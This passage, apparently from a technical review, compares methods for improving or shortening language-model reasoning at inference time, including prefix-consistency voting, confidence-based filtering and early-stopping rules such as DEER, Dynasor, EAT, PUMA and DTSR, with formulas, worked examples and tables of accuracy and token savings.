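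Ma and Zhang then sampled eight more responses from the same model and replaced the winning answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. Replacements were rare when five or six had to agree, and there were none when seven or eight had to. Having the model write and run programs worked better. With a threshold of six, programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and replaced no correct ones. More reasoning by the same model tends to confirm the answer it already favors, while a program gives it a different way to work out the problem.

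### Prefix consistency

Iwase and colleagues judge how far to trust each of several separate attempts by cutting its trace after 75 percent of its tokens and letting the model finish it once more. This gives two answers per trace. An answer that appears both times gets a consistency score c of 1, and an answer that appears only once gets ½. They weight each vote by c, c² or c³, so a repeated answer counts two, four or eight times as much as one that appears once. They then choose the answer with the largest total weight across all the traces.

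Suppose five separate attempts at the counting example, where 60 is correct, end in 70, 70, 70, 60 and 60, and finishing each one again gives 70, 60, 50, 60 and 60, in the same order. A plain vote over the original attempts returns 70, three to two. With cubic weights, 60 gets 1 + 1 + ⅛ = 2.125 and 70 gets 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so the correct answer wins.

With linear weights, the method is a plain vote over all the answers, old and new, because each appearance of an answer adds ½ to its total. Here 60 appears five times among the ten answers and 70 appears four times. Only the quadratic and cubic versions give an answer extra weight for reappearing.

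The experiments covered five open-weight models: two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, two Nemotron models from NVIDIA and one Ministral model from Mistral. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and from FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems. On every combination of model and test set, right answers came back more often than wrong ones. These are the rates on FrontierScience-Olympiad, averaged over questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong:

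| Model | Right answers that return (%) | Wrong answers that return (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 22.3 | 43.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.4 | 14.0 | 41.4 |
| Nemotron 3, 30B | 50.9 | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Nemotron 2, 9B | 45.0 | 37.5 | 7.4 |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 56.4 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

A common measure of such a signal is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless signal scores 0.5. With one new ending per trace, the AUROC is ½ plus half the gap, which gives 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b in the table. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. The other signals, mostly based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, often scored close to 0.5 on the harder tests.

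### When can a minority answer win?

Iwase and colleagues prove a theorem about when the weighted vote finds the right answer. It assumes that a question has only two possible answers and that the number of traces grows without limit. Let π be the share of traces that are right, r_C the rate at which right answers return, and r_W the rate at which wrong ones do. If r_C is larger than r_W, the right answer wins whenever

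$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

The plain vote recovers the right answer only if π, the share of traces that are correct, is above one half. With the rates for gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the weighted vote's threshold is 22.3/(66.0 + 22.3), or about 25 percent, so it would recover the right answer even if 74 percent of the traces were wrong.

In the proof, each trace whose answer returns adds a full vote to that answer. A trace that gives one answer and then the other adds equal weight to both, so it does not affect the result. The right answer therefore wins when the share of traces in which it returns, πr_C, exceeds the share in which the wrong answer returns, (1 − π)r_W. Rearranging this inequality gives the threshold, which is the same for linear, quadratic and cubic weights.

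The theorem is correct, but the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to real questions. With only two possible answers, any trace that changes from a wrong answer must change to the right one. If 30 percent of traces are right, then 54 percent of all traces (0.7 × 0.777) would go from wrong to right when the model finishes them again, and only 10 percent (0.3 × 0.34) would go from right to wrong. There is little reason to expect the new endings to be so much better than the old ones, since both are sampled from the same model and the same prefix.

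If the trace were cut after a fixed number of tokens, the two kinds of change would be equally common. With two possible answers, this means that π(1 − r_C) = (1 − π)(1 − r_W), so the theorem's condition reduces to π > ½, the same as for the plain vote. Cutting at three quarters of the length weakens this argument a little, because the position of the cut depends on where the original trace ended, but that dependence would hardly explain a fivefold difference.

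The method can help more when a question has many possible answers. Suppose 35 percent of prefixes always lead to the right answer. The other 65 percent lead to one popular wrong answer 60 percent of the time and to scattered mistakes otherwise. The popular wrong answer then wins a plain vote, 39 percent to 35. Cubic weights reverse this because they favor answers that a prefix leads to consistently. The right answer scores 0.35 per trace and the popular wrong one 0.27. Linear weights don't help, because they give the same shares as the plain vote.

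So prefix consistency can select a correct minority answer if the traces that found it usually reach it again when cut short and finished anew, while the traces behind the leading wrong answer repeat theirs less often. If the wrong answer came back just as often, finishing the traces again would not reveal the mistake, however many times it was done.

### How large are the savings?

Iwase and colleagues compared how many tokens each method needed to get 99 percent of the way from the accuracy of a single attempt to the accuracy at which the plain vote levels off. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the plain vote, and at best 21 times fewer, counting the tokens for the new endings.

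The number of tokens prefix consistency saves depends heavily on the accuracy target, because the plain vote approaches its plateau very slowly. For gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a single attempt is right 33.8 percent of the time and the vote levels off at 50 percent. The plain vote takes 107,000 tokens per question to cover 90 percent of that distance and 2.5 million to cover 99 percent. Prefix consistency uses about half as many tokens at the first target and a twentieth as many at the second. The 21-fold saving therefore applies to a target only about 1.5 points of accuracy above the one where the saving is about half.

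Part of the saving arises because a second answer that regenerates only the last quarter of a trace takes about a quarter of the compute of a new attempt. Two answers with correlation ρ are worth 2/(1 + ρ) independent votes and use the compute of 1.25 attempts, so they provide more independent votes than separate attempts with the same compute if ρ is below 0.6. Even with no correlation, this would reduce compute by a factor of only 1.6. Larger savings require the extra weight on returning answers to raise the accuracy at which the vote levels off. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, for example, Ministral's plain vote leveled off at 14 percent, while a weighted vote reached 17 percent.

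Prefix consistency failed to save tokens when right answers came back only slightly more often than wrong ones, or when the plain vote had little room to improve. Nemotron 2 on FrontierScience-Olympiad was an example of the first case. On AIME 2025, Nemotron 3 was already right 90 percent of the time with a single attempt, and prefix consistency used more tokens than the plain vote. A simpler method, which stops sampling once one answer has a clear lead, needed about a fifth as many.

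Right answers also came back less often on harder questions, while the rate for wrong answers changed little, so the signal is weaker on the questions where voting most needs improving. Iwase and colleagues' error margins cover only the randomness of drawing attempts from a stored pool, not how much the results might change with another few dozen competition questions.

### A large test that found no gain from weighting

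The results in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) seem to point the other way. Althoubi took eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from eight models and compared the plain vote with seven weighted votes. Six used a single signal as the weight: a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, the entropy of its token predictions, the probability of its answer, the length of the response, agreement among the eight answers, or the number of hedging words. The seventh used a fitted combination of all six.

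Across five test sets, this made 7 × 8 × 5 = 280 comparisons. Some of these would look significant by chance, so Althoubi applied a standard correction for multiple tests, after which none showed a significant improvement. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

The weighted votes could make little difference because they returned the same result as the plain vote in 98.5 percent of cases. Where the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. Weighting by agreement will almost always leave the result unchanged, since it adds weight to the answer that already has the most votes. The average gain was 0.15 points on the 500-question test set and 0.6 points on the 90-question one. Tests of this size can't reliably detect gains that small, so the study is stronger evidence against large benefits than against small ones.

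Prefix consistency was not among the seven methods Althoubi compared. Althoubi's signals all come from the eight responses and need no further sampling, whereas prefix consistency uses extra tokens to generate new endings and adds their answers to the vote. Like Althoubi, Iwase and colleagues found that several signals that need no further sampling barely separated right from wrong attempts. For Ministral, three of them ranked wrong attempts above right ones on every test. But Iwase and colleagues did not apply a correction like Althoubi's to prefix consistency, their own method, and nobody has yet added it to Althoubi's comparison.

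Althoubi also shows why votes over separate attempts have limits of their own. For each question, the study measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If a question has n wrong answers and nₐ of them equal a, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the wrong answers 70, 70, 70, 50 and 40, the measure is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. Qwen3 can answer with its thinking mode on or off, and turning it on raised the measure in all ten combinations of model size and test set. On MATH-500, the measure rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Thinking made errors less common but more alike, and voting can't remove an error that most attempts share.

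The two effects roughly cancel. With thinking, the share of questions where most answers were wrong fell from 37 to 14 percent, so there were far fewer questions for a vote to get wrong. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors with or without thinking.

### Dropping attempts instead of weighting them

Althoubi tested only methods that keep all the attempts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, also discard some, using a confidence score based on the model's token probabilities. At each position they take the k most probable tokens and compute

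$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

where P_i(j) is the probability of the j-th of these tokens. The score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the others are then very negative. For k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score of a trace can be the average over all its tokens, over its last 2,048 tokens, or over its least confident stretches.

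With 512 traces per question, weighting the votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of the 14 combinations of model and test set that Fu and colleagues report. That fits Althoubi's result. Keeping only the 10 percent of traces with the most confident endings had much larger effects, raising accuracy in 11 of the combinations and lowering it in three. It raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6 to 83.9 percent on HMMT 2025, a mathematics tournament, but lowered gpt-oss-120b from 92.9 to 88.9 percent on the same test. Filtering can hurt when a model is confident in a wrong answer, because too few other traces may remain to outvote it.

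Fu and colleagues also use the score to save tokens. Their system first completes 16 traces to set a threshold. It then abandons any later trace whose confidence falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once the answers agree well enough. This used up to 84.7 percent fewer tokens than completing every trace.

### Choosing which attempts to finish

A system could save more by deciding early which traces are worth finishing. Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, call their version prefix-guided sampling. The model writes the first 4,096 tokens of many traces, which is about 22 percent of a full trace for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The system ranks these prefixes by confidence and finishes only the best 30 percent. For a budget of B tokens, a prefix length of k, a full length of T and a share α of prefixes kept, the number of finished traces is

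$$M = \frac{\alpha B}{k + \alpha(T-k)}$$

A budget that would pay for 100 ordinary traces thus pays for about 220 prefixes, of which the system finishes 66.

The early signal is very weak. On mathematics questions, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.74 when Ren and colleagues computed it near the end of full traces, but only 0.55 on the prefixes. They argue that a weak signal is enough when the right answer and its strongest rival are nearly tied. For M independent traces, the chance that the right answer wins is approximately

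$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the average lead of the right answer per trace, and σ is the standard deviation of that lead. Suppose 48 percent of traces are right and the other 52 percent share one wrong answer, so μ is −0.04 and σ about 1. A vote over 200 traces is then right 29 percent of the time. If selecting prefixes raises the share of right traces to 51 percent, a vote over the 132 that the same budget can finish is right 59 percent of the time. On questions with a clear leader, such a small shift makes no difference, and neither does the loss of a third of the votes.

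Prefix-guided sampling reached the accuracy of the corresponding confidence-based vote with fewer tokens in 54 of 60 settings, and with less than half as many in 27. With a million tokens per question on CMIMC 2025, another mathematics competition, the plain vote got 56.3 percent right. Keeping only the most confident tenth of full traces gave 59.6 percent, and selecting prefixes first gave 66.2 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, where the confidence scores are poor even for full traces, none of the main versions of prefix-guided sampling beat Qwen3's plain vote at that budget.

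Small budgets are also a problem. With 100,000 tokens, enough for about five full traces, the strictest version leaves only one trace for the vote and did no better on average than its counterpart without prefix selection. With larger budgets, prefix-guided sampling can shorten the running time, because long traces occupy a computer's memory until they end. On four graphics processors, it cut the time from 58.5 to 40.6 minutes even though it generated 8 percent more tokens.

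An earlier method goes further and finishes only one attempt. In *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Otth, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model write eight 32-token openings and complete the one with the highest confidence. Average accuracy rose from 47.3 to 49.7 percent. A vote over eight full attempts reached 51.1 percent but took almost six times as long. However, this was not a reasoning model, and its answers were short. In the long traces that Ren and colleagues studied, confidence over the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens carried almost no information about whether the answer would be right.

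## How can a system tell when to stop thinking?

A system that monitors a trace as it is generated can save roughly a fifth to a third of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, but waiting until the answer stops changing is not enough on its own. The savings in time are smaller, and some stopping rules take longer than generating the full trace because they keep interrupting the model. To decide when to stop, the system can use only the text so far and the model's probabilities. None of the rules below changes the reasoning model, and nearly all require no training.

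### Fixed budgets

The simplest rule is a limit on the number of tokens, which Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) used with their model s1 and called budget forcing. When the trace reaches the limit, the program inserts the closing marker and "Final Answer:" to make the model answer (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*). The program can also enforce a minimum by inserting "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop too soon, as Ghosal and colleagues did. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) reports that making the model continue in this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent, or two more questions out of 30.

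Alibaba's thinking budget for Qwen3 also closes the thinking section at a limit. Commercial services let developers set a token limit or choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high. The effort level makes the model think more or less without fixing a length. The user picks the setting before the model starts, so it can't change with the model's progress.

Questions differ too much for one limit on thinking to suit them all. Yang and colleagues took finished traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and cut each off after the first fifth of its segments. The model kept 61 percent of its correct answers on MATH-500 but only 35 percent on GPQA-Diamond.

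The smallest budget is no thinking. When Min and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking skip its thinking section, average accuracy on their five test sets fell from 81.7 to 68.8 percent, and the model used 45 percent fewer tokens. Skipping it halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small model from NVIDIA, and raised its token use by 80 percent, possibly because the model wrote more in the answer instead.

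### Stopping when the model is confident

Yang and colleagues proposed a rule that adapts to each trace, called DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning). It works in four steps:

1. The model thinks until it is about to write "Wait".
2. The program replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The program calculates how confident the model was in the trial answer.
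4. If the confidence is above a threshold, the program closes the thinking section and the model writes its solution. Otherwise, the program deletes the trial answer and the model continues from "Wait".

For a trial answer of n tokens, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v} p_i(v)$$

where p_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i. Under greedy decoding, this is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. If the model writes 60 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the confidence is 0.98. With 0.99 and 0.80, it is about 0.90. Thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results on MATH-500, so the first answer would end the thinking and the second would not.

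Yang and colleagues tested DEER on four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond. Responses became 31 to 43 percent shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the version published in 2026, they extended the tests to 11 models and 10 test sets. Responses were 19 to 80 percent shorter, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 5 points.

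Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from a weak baseline. With full traces, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Min and colleagues measured 49 percent for the same model. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding and show a trace in which the model checks its work in an endless loop and never answers. Any rule that ends such traces will raise accuracy. When Min and colleagues sampled the traces instead, DEER saved 21.5 percent of the tokens and left the model's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.9 percent compared with 58.0 percent without it.

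The choice of cue word also affects token savings and accuracy. With the 14-billion-parameter model, "Wait" came up every 126 tokens on average and "Alternatively" every 443. Checking at "Alternatively" saved 31 percent of tokens, compared with 43 percent at "Wait", but accuracy was higher (72.6 percent compared with 69.3). Yang and colleagues suggest that trial answers are better after longer segments because those segments contain more complete reasoning.

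DEER relies on the closing marker to end the thinking. Koh and colleagues later found that this doesn't always work with QwQ-32B. With that model, DEER shortened responses by 24 percent but made three additional errors.

DEER also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *When Is Thinking Enough?* that Qwen3 models are often too confident. For these models, DEER also requires the model to write the closing marker on its own after the trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues tested each condition separately on MATH-500, confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and the marker alone did better. For Qwen3, stopping on its own after an answer is therefore a better sign that the model is ready than the probability of the answer.

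Averaging can also hide uncertainty in long answers. If 19 tokens of a 20-token answer are certain and the other has a probability of 0.5, the average confidence is 0.975, which is high enough to stop. Yang and colleagues found this problem in programming tasks, where many tokens follow automatically from the ones before.

### Stopping when the answers agree

A system can also take several forced answers in a row and stop when they agree. This is the approach of Dynasor, a system by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*. Every 64 tokens, the program adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box. It records the forced answer, deletes the added text and lets the model continue. For the answers y₁, y₂ and so on, it calculates the share of the last w answers that equal the newest one:

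$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

Thinking ends when this share reaches a threshold. The program ignores answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm", which suggest that the model is still unsure.

In the counting example, the forced answers after the five steps are 50, 70, 60, 60 and 70. If two answers in a row must agree, the rule stops the trace after the fourth step with 60, which is correct, and avoids the mistake in the fifth. If three must agree, the rule never stops the trace, because no more than two answers in a row are the same, and the model answers 70.

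Real traces include both good and bad stops. Fu and colleagues describe a MATH-500 question on which a 7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer after about 300 tokens, then used many more to check it. If every probe from token 320 onwards returned that answer, a rule that needs three matching answers would stop at token 448 with the correct answer.

Mo and colleagues show the opposite case, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on another MATH-500 question. The model gave 37 as its forced answer ten times in a row. A three-answer rule stops at token 256 and returns 37, but the model reached the correct answer, 46, when it could continue. Even a rule that required ten matching answers would have stopped too soon. The program can't distinguish the two traces because it checks only whether an answer repeats.

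Fu and colleagues report that Dynasor used 11 to 29 percent fewer tokens at the same accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. They also prove that stopping on stable answers is safe if the model's predictions eventually stop changing and the window of answers is long enough to detect this. But nobody knows in advance how long the window must be for a given question, and the answer 37 was stable for about 640 tokens.

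Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, also look for the point after which the answer no longer changes, and measure what share of the reasoning comes before it. On a set of factual questions, this share was most often near zero, so the model hardly needed to reason. It was most often around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024. On these harder tests, even a rule that recognized this point perfectly would therefore save only about 10 to 20 percent of a typical trace. When Min and colleagues ran a rule of this kind on three models, it saved 82 to 91 percent of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 23 to 59 points, so it must have stopped most traces long before their answers stopped changing.

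### Why agreement is a weak signal

A forced answer may be stable only because the same phrase produces the same guess each time. Mo and colleagues tested this by using two different phrases to force answers from identical prefixes. The two answers differed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of each trace and 16 percent of the time in the final third. Early answers therefore often depend on the wording of the phrase, and repeating the same phrase can't reveal this.

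Two reviewers also sorted 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed on a wrong result. They judged that the model had settled on the wrong answer in only a quarter of the cases and had not yet settled on any answer in 57 percent. They attributed the agreement in the rest to side effects of the answer format. The cases come from one model on MATH-500 with a limit of 3,072 tokens, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

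The obvious remedy is to require more answers to agree. Mo and colleagues measured how well this works on 3,420 traces from the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B:

| Answers that must agree | Tokens saved (%) | Stops on an answer that the trace later abandons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 60 |
| 12 | 32 | 10.6 |
| 24 | 13 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.2 |

Stopping early can help when the model would have gone on to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With 12 answers, this was true of 16 of the 216 stops on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155, the rule returned a wrong answer where the full trace would have ended with the right one, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong. Stopping on agreement therefore prevented corrections about ten times as often as it prevented harmful overthinking.

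Mo and colleagues then tried 3,520 versions of the rule, with different windows and thresholds. They had set three standards for accuracy and savings in advance, and no version met any of them. DEER met all three. At a saving of 28 percent, DEER lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best agreement rule lost 6 points. At a saving of 33 percent, DEER lost 2 points and the best agreement rule lost 8.3.

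Unlike Mo and colleagues, Fu and colleagues didn't count the tokens for the forced answers, which helps explain why they found no loss. Another reason is that a rule tuned for one model and test set may do well there but not elsewhere. Dynasor's results vary widely between studies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Min and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy by 2 points and saved 3 percent of the tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), it lowered accuracy by 34.6 points and shortened the responses by 80 percent. The two groups used somewhat different test sets, but a gap this large must come mainly from the settings.

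### Measuring uncertainty with a single token

Writing out a trial answer takes time, so *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) uses only one prediction at each check. After each paragraph of the trace, the program temporarily adds the closing marker and "Final answer:", then calculates E, the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. Hammoud and colleagues apply the same formula to intermediate answers, but here it covers every token in the vocabulary and uses natural logarithms. If the model gives 6 and 7 a probability of 50 percent each as the first token of its answer, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives 6 a probability of 99 percent and 7 the remaining 1 percent, the entropy is 0.06.

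The thinking ends when the entropy stops changing, whatever its level. To detect this, the program keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, and updates them after each paragraph:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha E, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(E-M)^2$$

The constant α sets how quickly old values fade, and 0.2 worked well on most problems. The model stops thinking when V falls below a threshold, such as 0.001.

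Suppose the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.02 when the entropy drops to 0.1 and stays there. The drop first raises the variance to 0.048 after one paragraph. The variance then falls slowly and passes below 0.001 only at the 25th paragraph. This delay protects against stopping during a brief pause, but it also limits how much computation the rule saves. Because the rule tests for stability, it can stop on a settled wrong answer as easily as on a right one.

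On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the method used 12 to 22 percent fewer tokens than a fixed limit per question that reached the same accuracy. This is a stricter comparison than one with full traces, because a fixed limit already saves some tokens. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token, and less than a tenth of a second even after 8,000 tokens of reasoning. On MATH-500, the method did about as well as a confidence score like DEER's calculated over five tokens, with a fifth of the computation. Counting the different answers among several samples also worked, but only with 16 or more samples at each check, which used far more tokens than stopping early could save.

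The entropy can come from a different model than the one doing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide when to stop one with 70 billion. They also used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saved at least a minute on each of three AIME questions. This required only the text of the trace, which Claude 3.7 returned in full. Current Claude models don't return the full trace.

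The method works poorly on questions the model can't solve. On many of these, the entropy keeps fluctuating and the model uses its whole budget. For GPQA-Diamond, Wang and colleagues therefore report results only for questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time. A real system couldn't select those questions in advance, so the savings on the full set would be smaller. The first token also reveals little about a long answer such as a computer program.

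### Checking whether the reasoning has started to repeat itself

Min and colleagues argue that confidence and agreement show only that the model has an answer ready, while it may still be exploring or correcting itself. Their method, PUMA, first checks whether the reasoning has stopped producing anything new. A small language model turns each step r_t of the trace into a list of numbers, f(r_t), that represents its meaning. The program compares the step with the k steps before it:

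$$s_t = \max_{t-k \le j < t} \cos\big(f(r_j), f(r_t)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, and it gets lower as their meanings differ more. By default, k is 1, and the program treats a step as redundant if the score is above 0.35. Min and colleagues trained the small model to distinguish steps that add something from steps that repeat earlier work, so PUMA needs some training, though not of the reasoning model.

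At a redundant step, the program forces an answer and measures its confidence. It does the same at the next redundant step, and ends the thinking if three conditions hold:

- The confidence in the first answer is above 0.98.
- The two answers are the same.
- The confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03.

PUMA also has a fallback for traces that repeat themselves. After 50 steps, it ends the thinking if several steps in a row are redundant and at least one earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

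This caution can backfire. In the counting example, the fourth step only confirms 60, so PUMA would probably mark it as redundant. The fifth step adds something new, so there is no second redundant step to complete the check. The model continues and ends with 70, whereas a rule that needs two matching answers would have stopped at 60.

Min and colleagues compared PUMA with the earlier methods on five test sets. The table shows the average accuracy and, in brackets, the percentage of tokens saved. A negative number means the method used more tokens than the full trace. The token counts include trial answers.

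| Method | DeepSeek 7B | Nemotron 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0 (0) | 64.3 (0) | 81.7 (0) |
| Answer convergence | 35.1 (81.9) | 21.9 (83.7) | 23.2 (90.9) |
| Dynasor | 45.9 (36.6) | 58.3 (−4.7) | 79.7 (3.0) |
| DEER | 57.9 (21.5) | 61.2 (−30.7) | 81.3 (22.4) |
| PUMA | 60.2 (35.6) | 64.7 (20.1) | 82.5 (28.2) |

PUMA has the highest accuracy in every column, but its gains over the full trace are doubtful. The average gives the two small AIME sets as much weight as the larger test sets. With the DeepSeek model, PUMA scored 10 points higher than the full trace on AIME 2024 and 3.4 points higher on AIME 2025, equivalent to four questions in total. It scored the same on GPQA-Diamond, 0.4 points lower on MATH-500 and 2 points lower on OlympiadBench. The results support the claim that PUMA saves tokens at about the same accuracy, but not that it makes models more accurate.

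They also tested PUMA with parts removed, again with the DeepSeek model. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the redundancy check and by 6.5 without the confidence check. So PUMA still depends heavily on the signals that Min and colleagues criticize, and the redundancy check mainly prevents the program from using them too early.

Without the fallback, which ends traces that keep repeating themselves, the saving fell from 35.6 to 22.6 percent, so more than a third of it came from the fallback. Across three models, 53 to 68 percent of the traces that the fallback ended had wrong answers both with and without it. Ending these traces doesn't reduce accuracy, but a system could also warn the user when it ends a trace this way, which PUMA doesn't do.

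### Stopping when the model is stuck

Guan and colleagues argue that models are often confident in a wrong answer partway through a trace, so rules based on trial answers stop them before they can correct it. Their method takes no trial answers. It lets the model keep thinking while it seems to be making progress and stops it when it seems lost.

The sign of being lost is a sudden increase in words such as "Wait" and "But". Guan and colleagues measured the entropy of 45.9 million tokens from three models. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, while words that mark a change of direction contributed much of it. The average entropy of a passage therefore gives a rough count of such words. If H_j is the entropy of the prediction for token j, the path deviation index after i tokens is

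$$R_i = \frac{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=i-W+1}^{i} H_j}{\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} H_j}$$

The numerator is the average uncertainty over the last W tokens, and the denominator is the average over the whole trace so far. Dividing by the trace's own average lets the same threshold work for models and questions with different usual levels of uncertainty. The index stays near 1 while the model works steadily. A window of 512 tokens and a threshold of 2 gave the best results. With that threshold, reasoning stops when the recent text is more than twice as uncertain as the whole trace so far. The program checks the index only at the kinds of words where DEER would take a trial answer.

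The formula also sets a minimum length. The total includes the entropies in the window, so the sum in the numerator can't exceed the sum in the denominator, and R_i can't exceed i/W. With these settings, the index can't rise above 2 before token 1,024, so the method can't shorten a trace that would have ended before then. This is one reason it saves little on easy questions.

It saves few tokens on harder ones too. The average length fell by 8 percent for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 6,814 to 6,280 tokens, and by less than 4 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The main benefit is accuracy, which rose by an average of 3.9 points across eight models. Most of the gain came from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

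As in several of the studies above, the token limit may explain much of the gain. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 32.3 percent right on GPQA-Diamond with full traces, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Dynasor lowered accuracy almost everywhere else, but here it raised accuracy to 45.5 percent by cutting the traces to under 1,900 tokens. This suggests that many of the full traces never reached an answer. Path monitoring, however, lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond to 24.8 percent, so it evidently didn't end the right traces.

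Hesitation can also be interpreted in different ways, because a model may produce words like "wait" when it is going in circles or when it has just noticed a mistake. Dynasor treats "wait" in a trial answer as a reason to continue, while Guan and colleagues treat a burst of such words as a reason to stop.

### Asking the model whether it has thought enough

Xiang and colleagues have the model judge whether it has reasoned enough. In their method, DTSR (Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning), a program checks the reasoning for words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But let me". When one appears, the program copies the question and the reasoning so far into a separate prompt, and the model rates from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient to solve the problem. The program closes the thinking section if the score is 100; otherwise, the model continues from where it was. The program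 waits at least 64 tokens between checks because these words often come close together. In one example, the model gave its reasoning a score of 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth.

On five sets of mathematics and science questions, DTSR shortened the responses of three Qwen3 models by 29 to 35 percent. Accuracy changed by −0.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, +0.4 for the 14-billion and −0.1 for the 32-billion. DEER shortened the same models' responses by 23 to 30 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. On programming tasks, where a trial answer would be a whole program, DTSR cut response length by more than half with a small loss of accuracy. DTSR can also handle open-ended questions, which have no short answer to compare or score.

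The separate prompt seems to help. When Xiang and colleagues asked for the score inside the running trace instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0 to 94.2 percent, a difference of only four questions, but the average response grew substantially, from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. They conclude that a model judges its reasoning better when it reads that reasoning as someone else's work.

The threshold had to be 100 out of 100 because lower ones made the model stop too soon and lose accuracy. The model must therefore often give high scores to unfinished reasoning, which is a reason to be wary of the scores. Xiang and colleagues tested only Qwen3, and other model families might use the scale differently.

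### Tokens saved and time saved

Most of these studies report savings in tokens, but not all count the tokens for the checks. Mo and colleagues use a formula that does. If the full trace has B tokens, and a rule stops it after s tokens and has spent p tokens on forced answers by then, the net saving is

$$\frac{B-(s+p)}{B}$$

Suppose the program forces an answer every 64 tokens, and each answer takes 32 tokens, the limit in their experiments. The forced answers then add one token for every two tokens of reasoning. Stopping after two thirds of the trace saves nothing, because the forced answers have used as many tokens as the last third would have. Most forced answers are shorter than the limit, but frequent checks can still use up the savings. The problem is worst when the answers are long. On a set of programming tasks, Min and colleagues found that the DeepSeek 7B model used three times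 as many tokens with Dynasor as it did when it produced full traces.

Even a real saving in tokens may not save time. Xiang and colleagues measured both for a Qwen3 model on MATH-500 and the AMC, a US high-school competition:

| Method | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 seconds | AMC tokens | AMC seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 4,480 | 3.1 | 6,562 | 8.3 |
| DEER | 2,601 | 4.2 | 4,514 | 15.6 |
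| DTSR | 2,247 | 1.9 | 3,975 | 6.2 |

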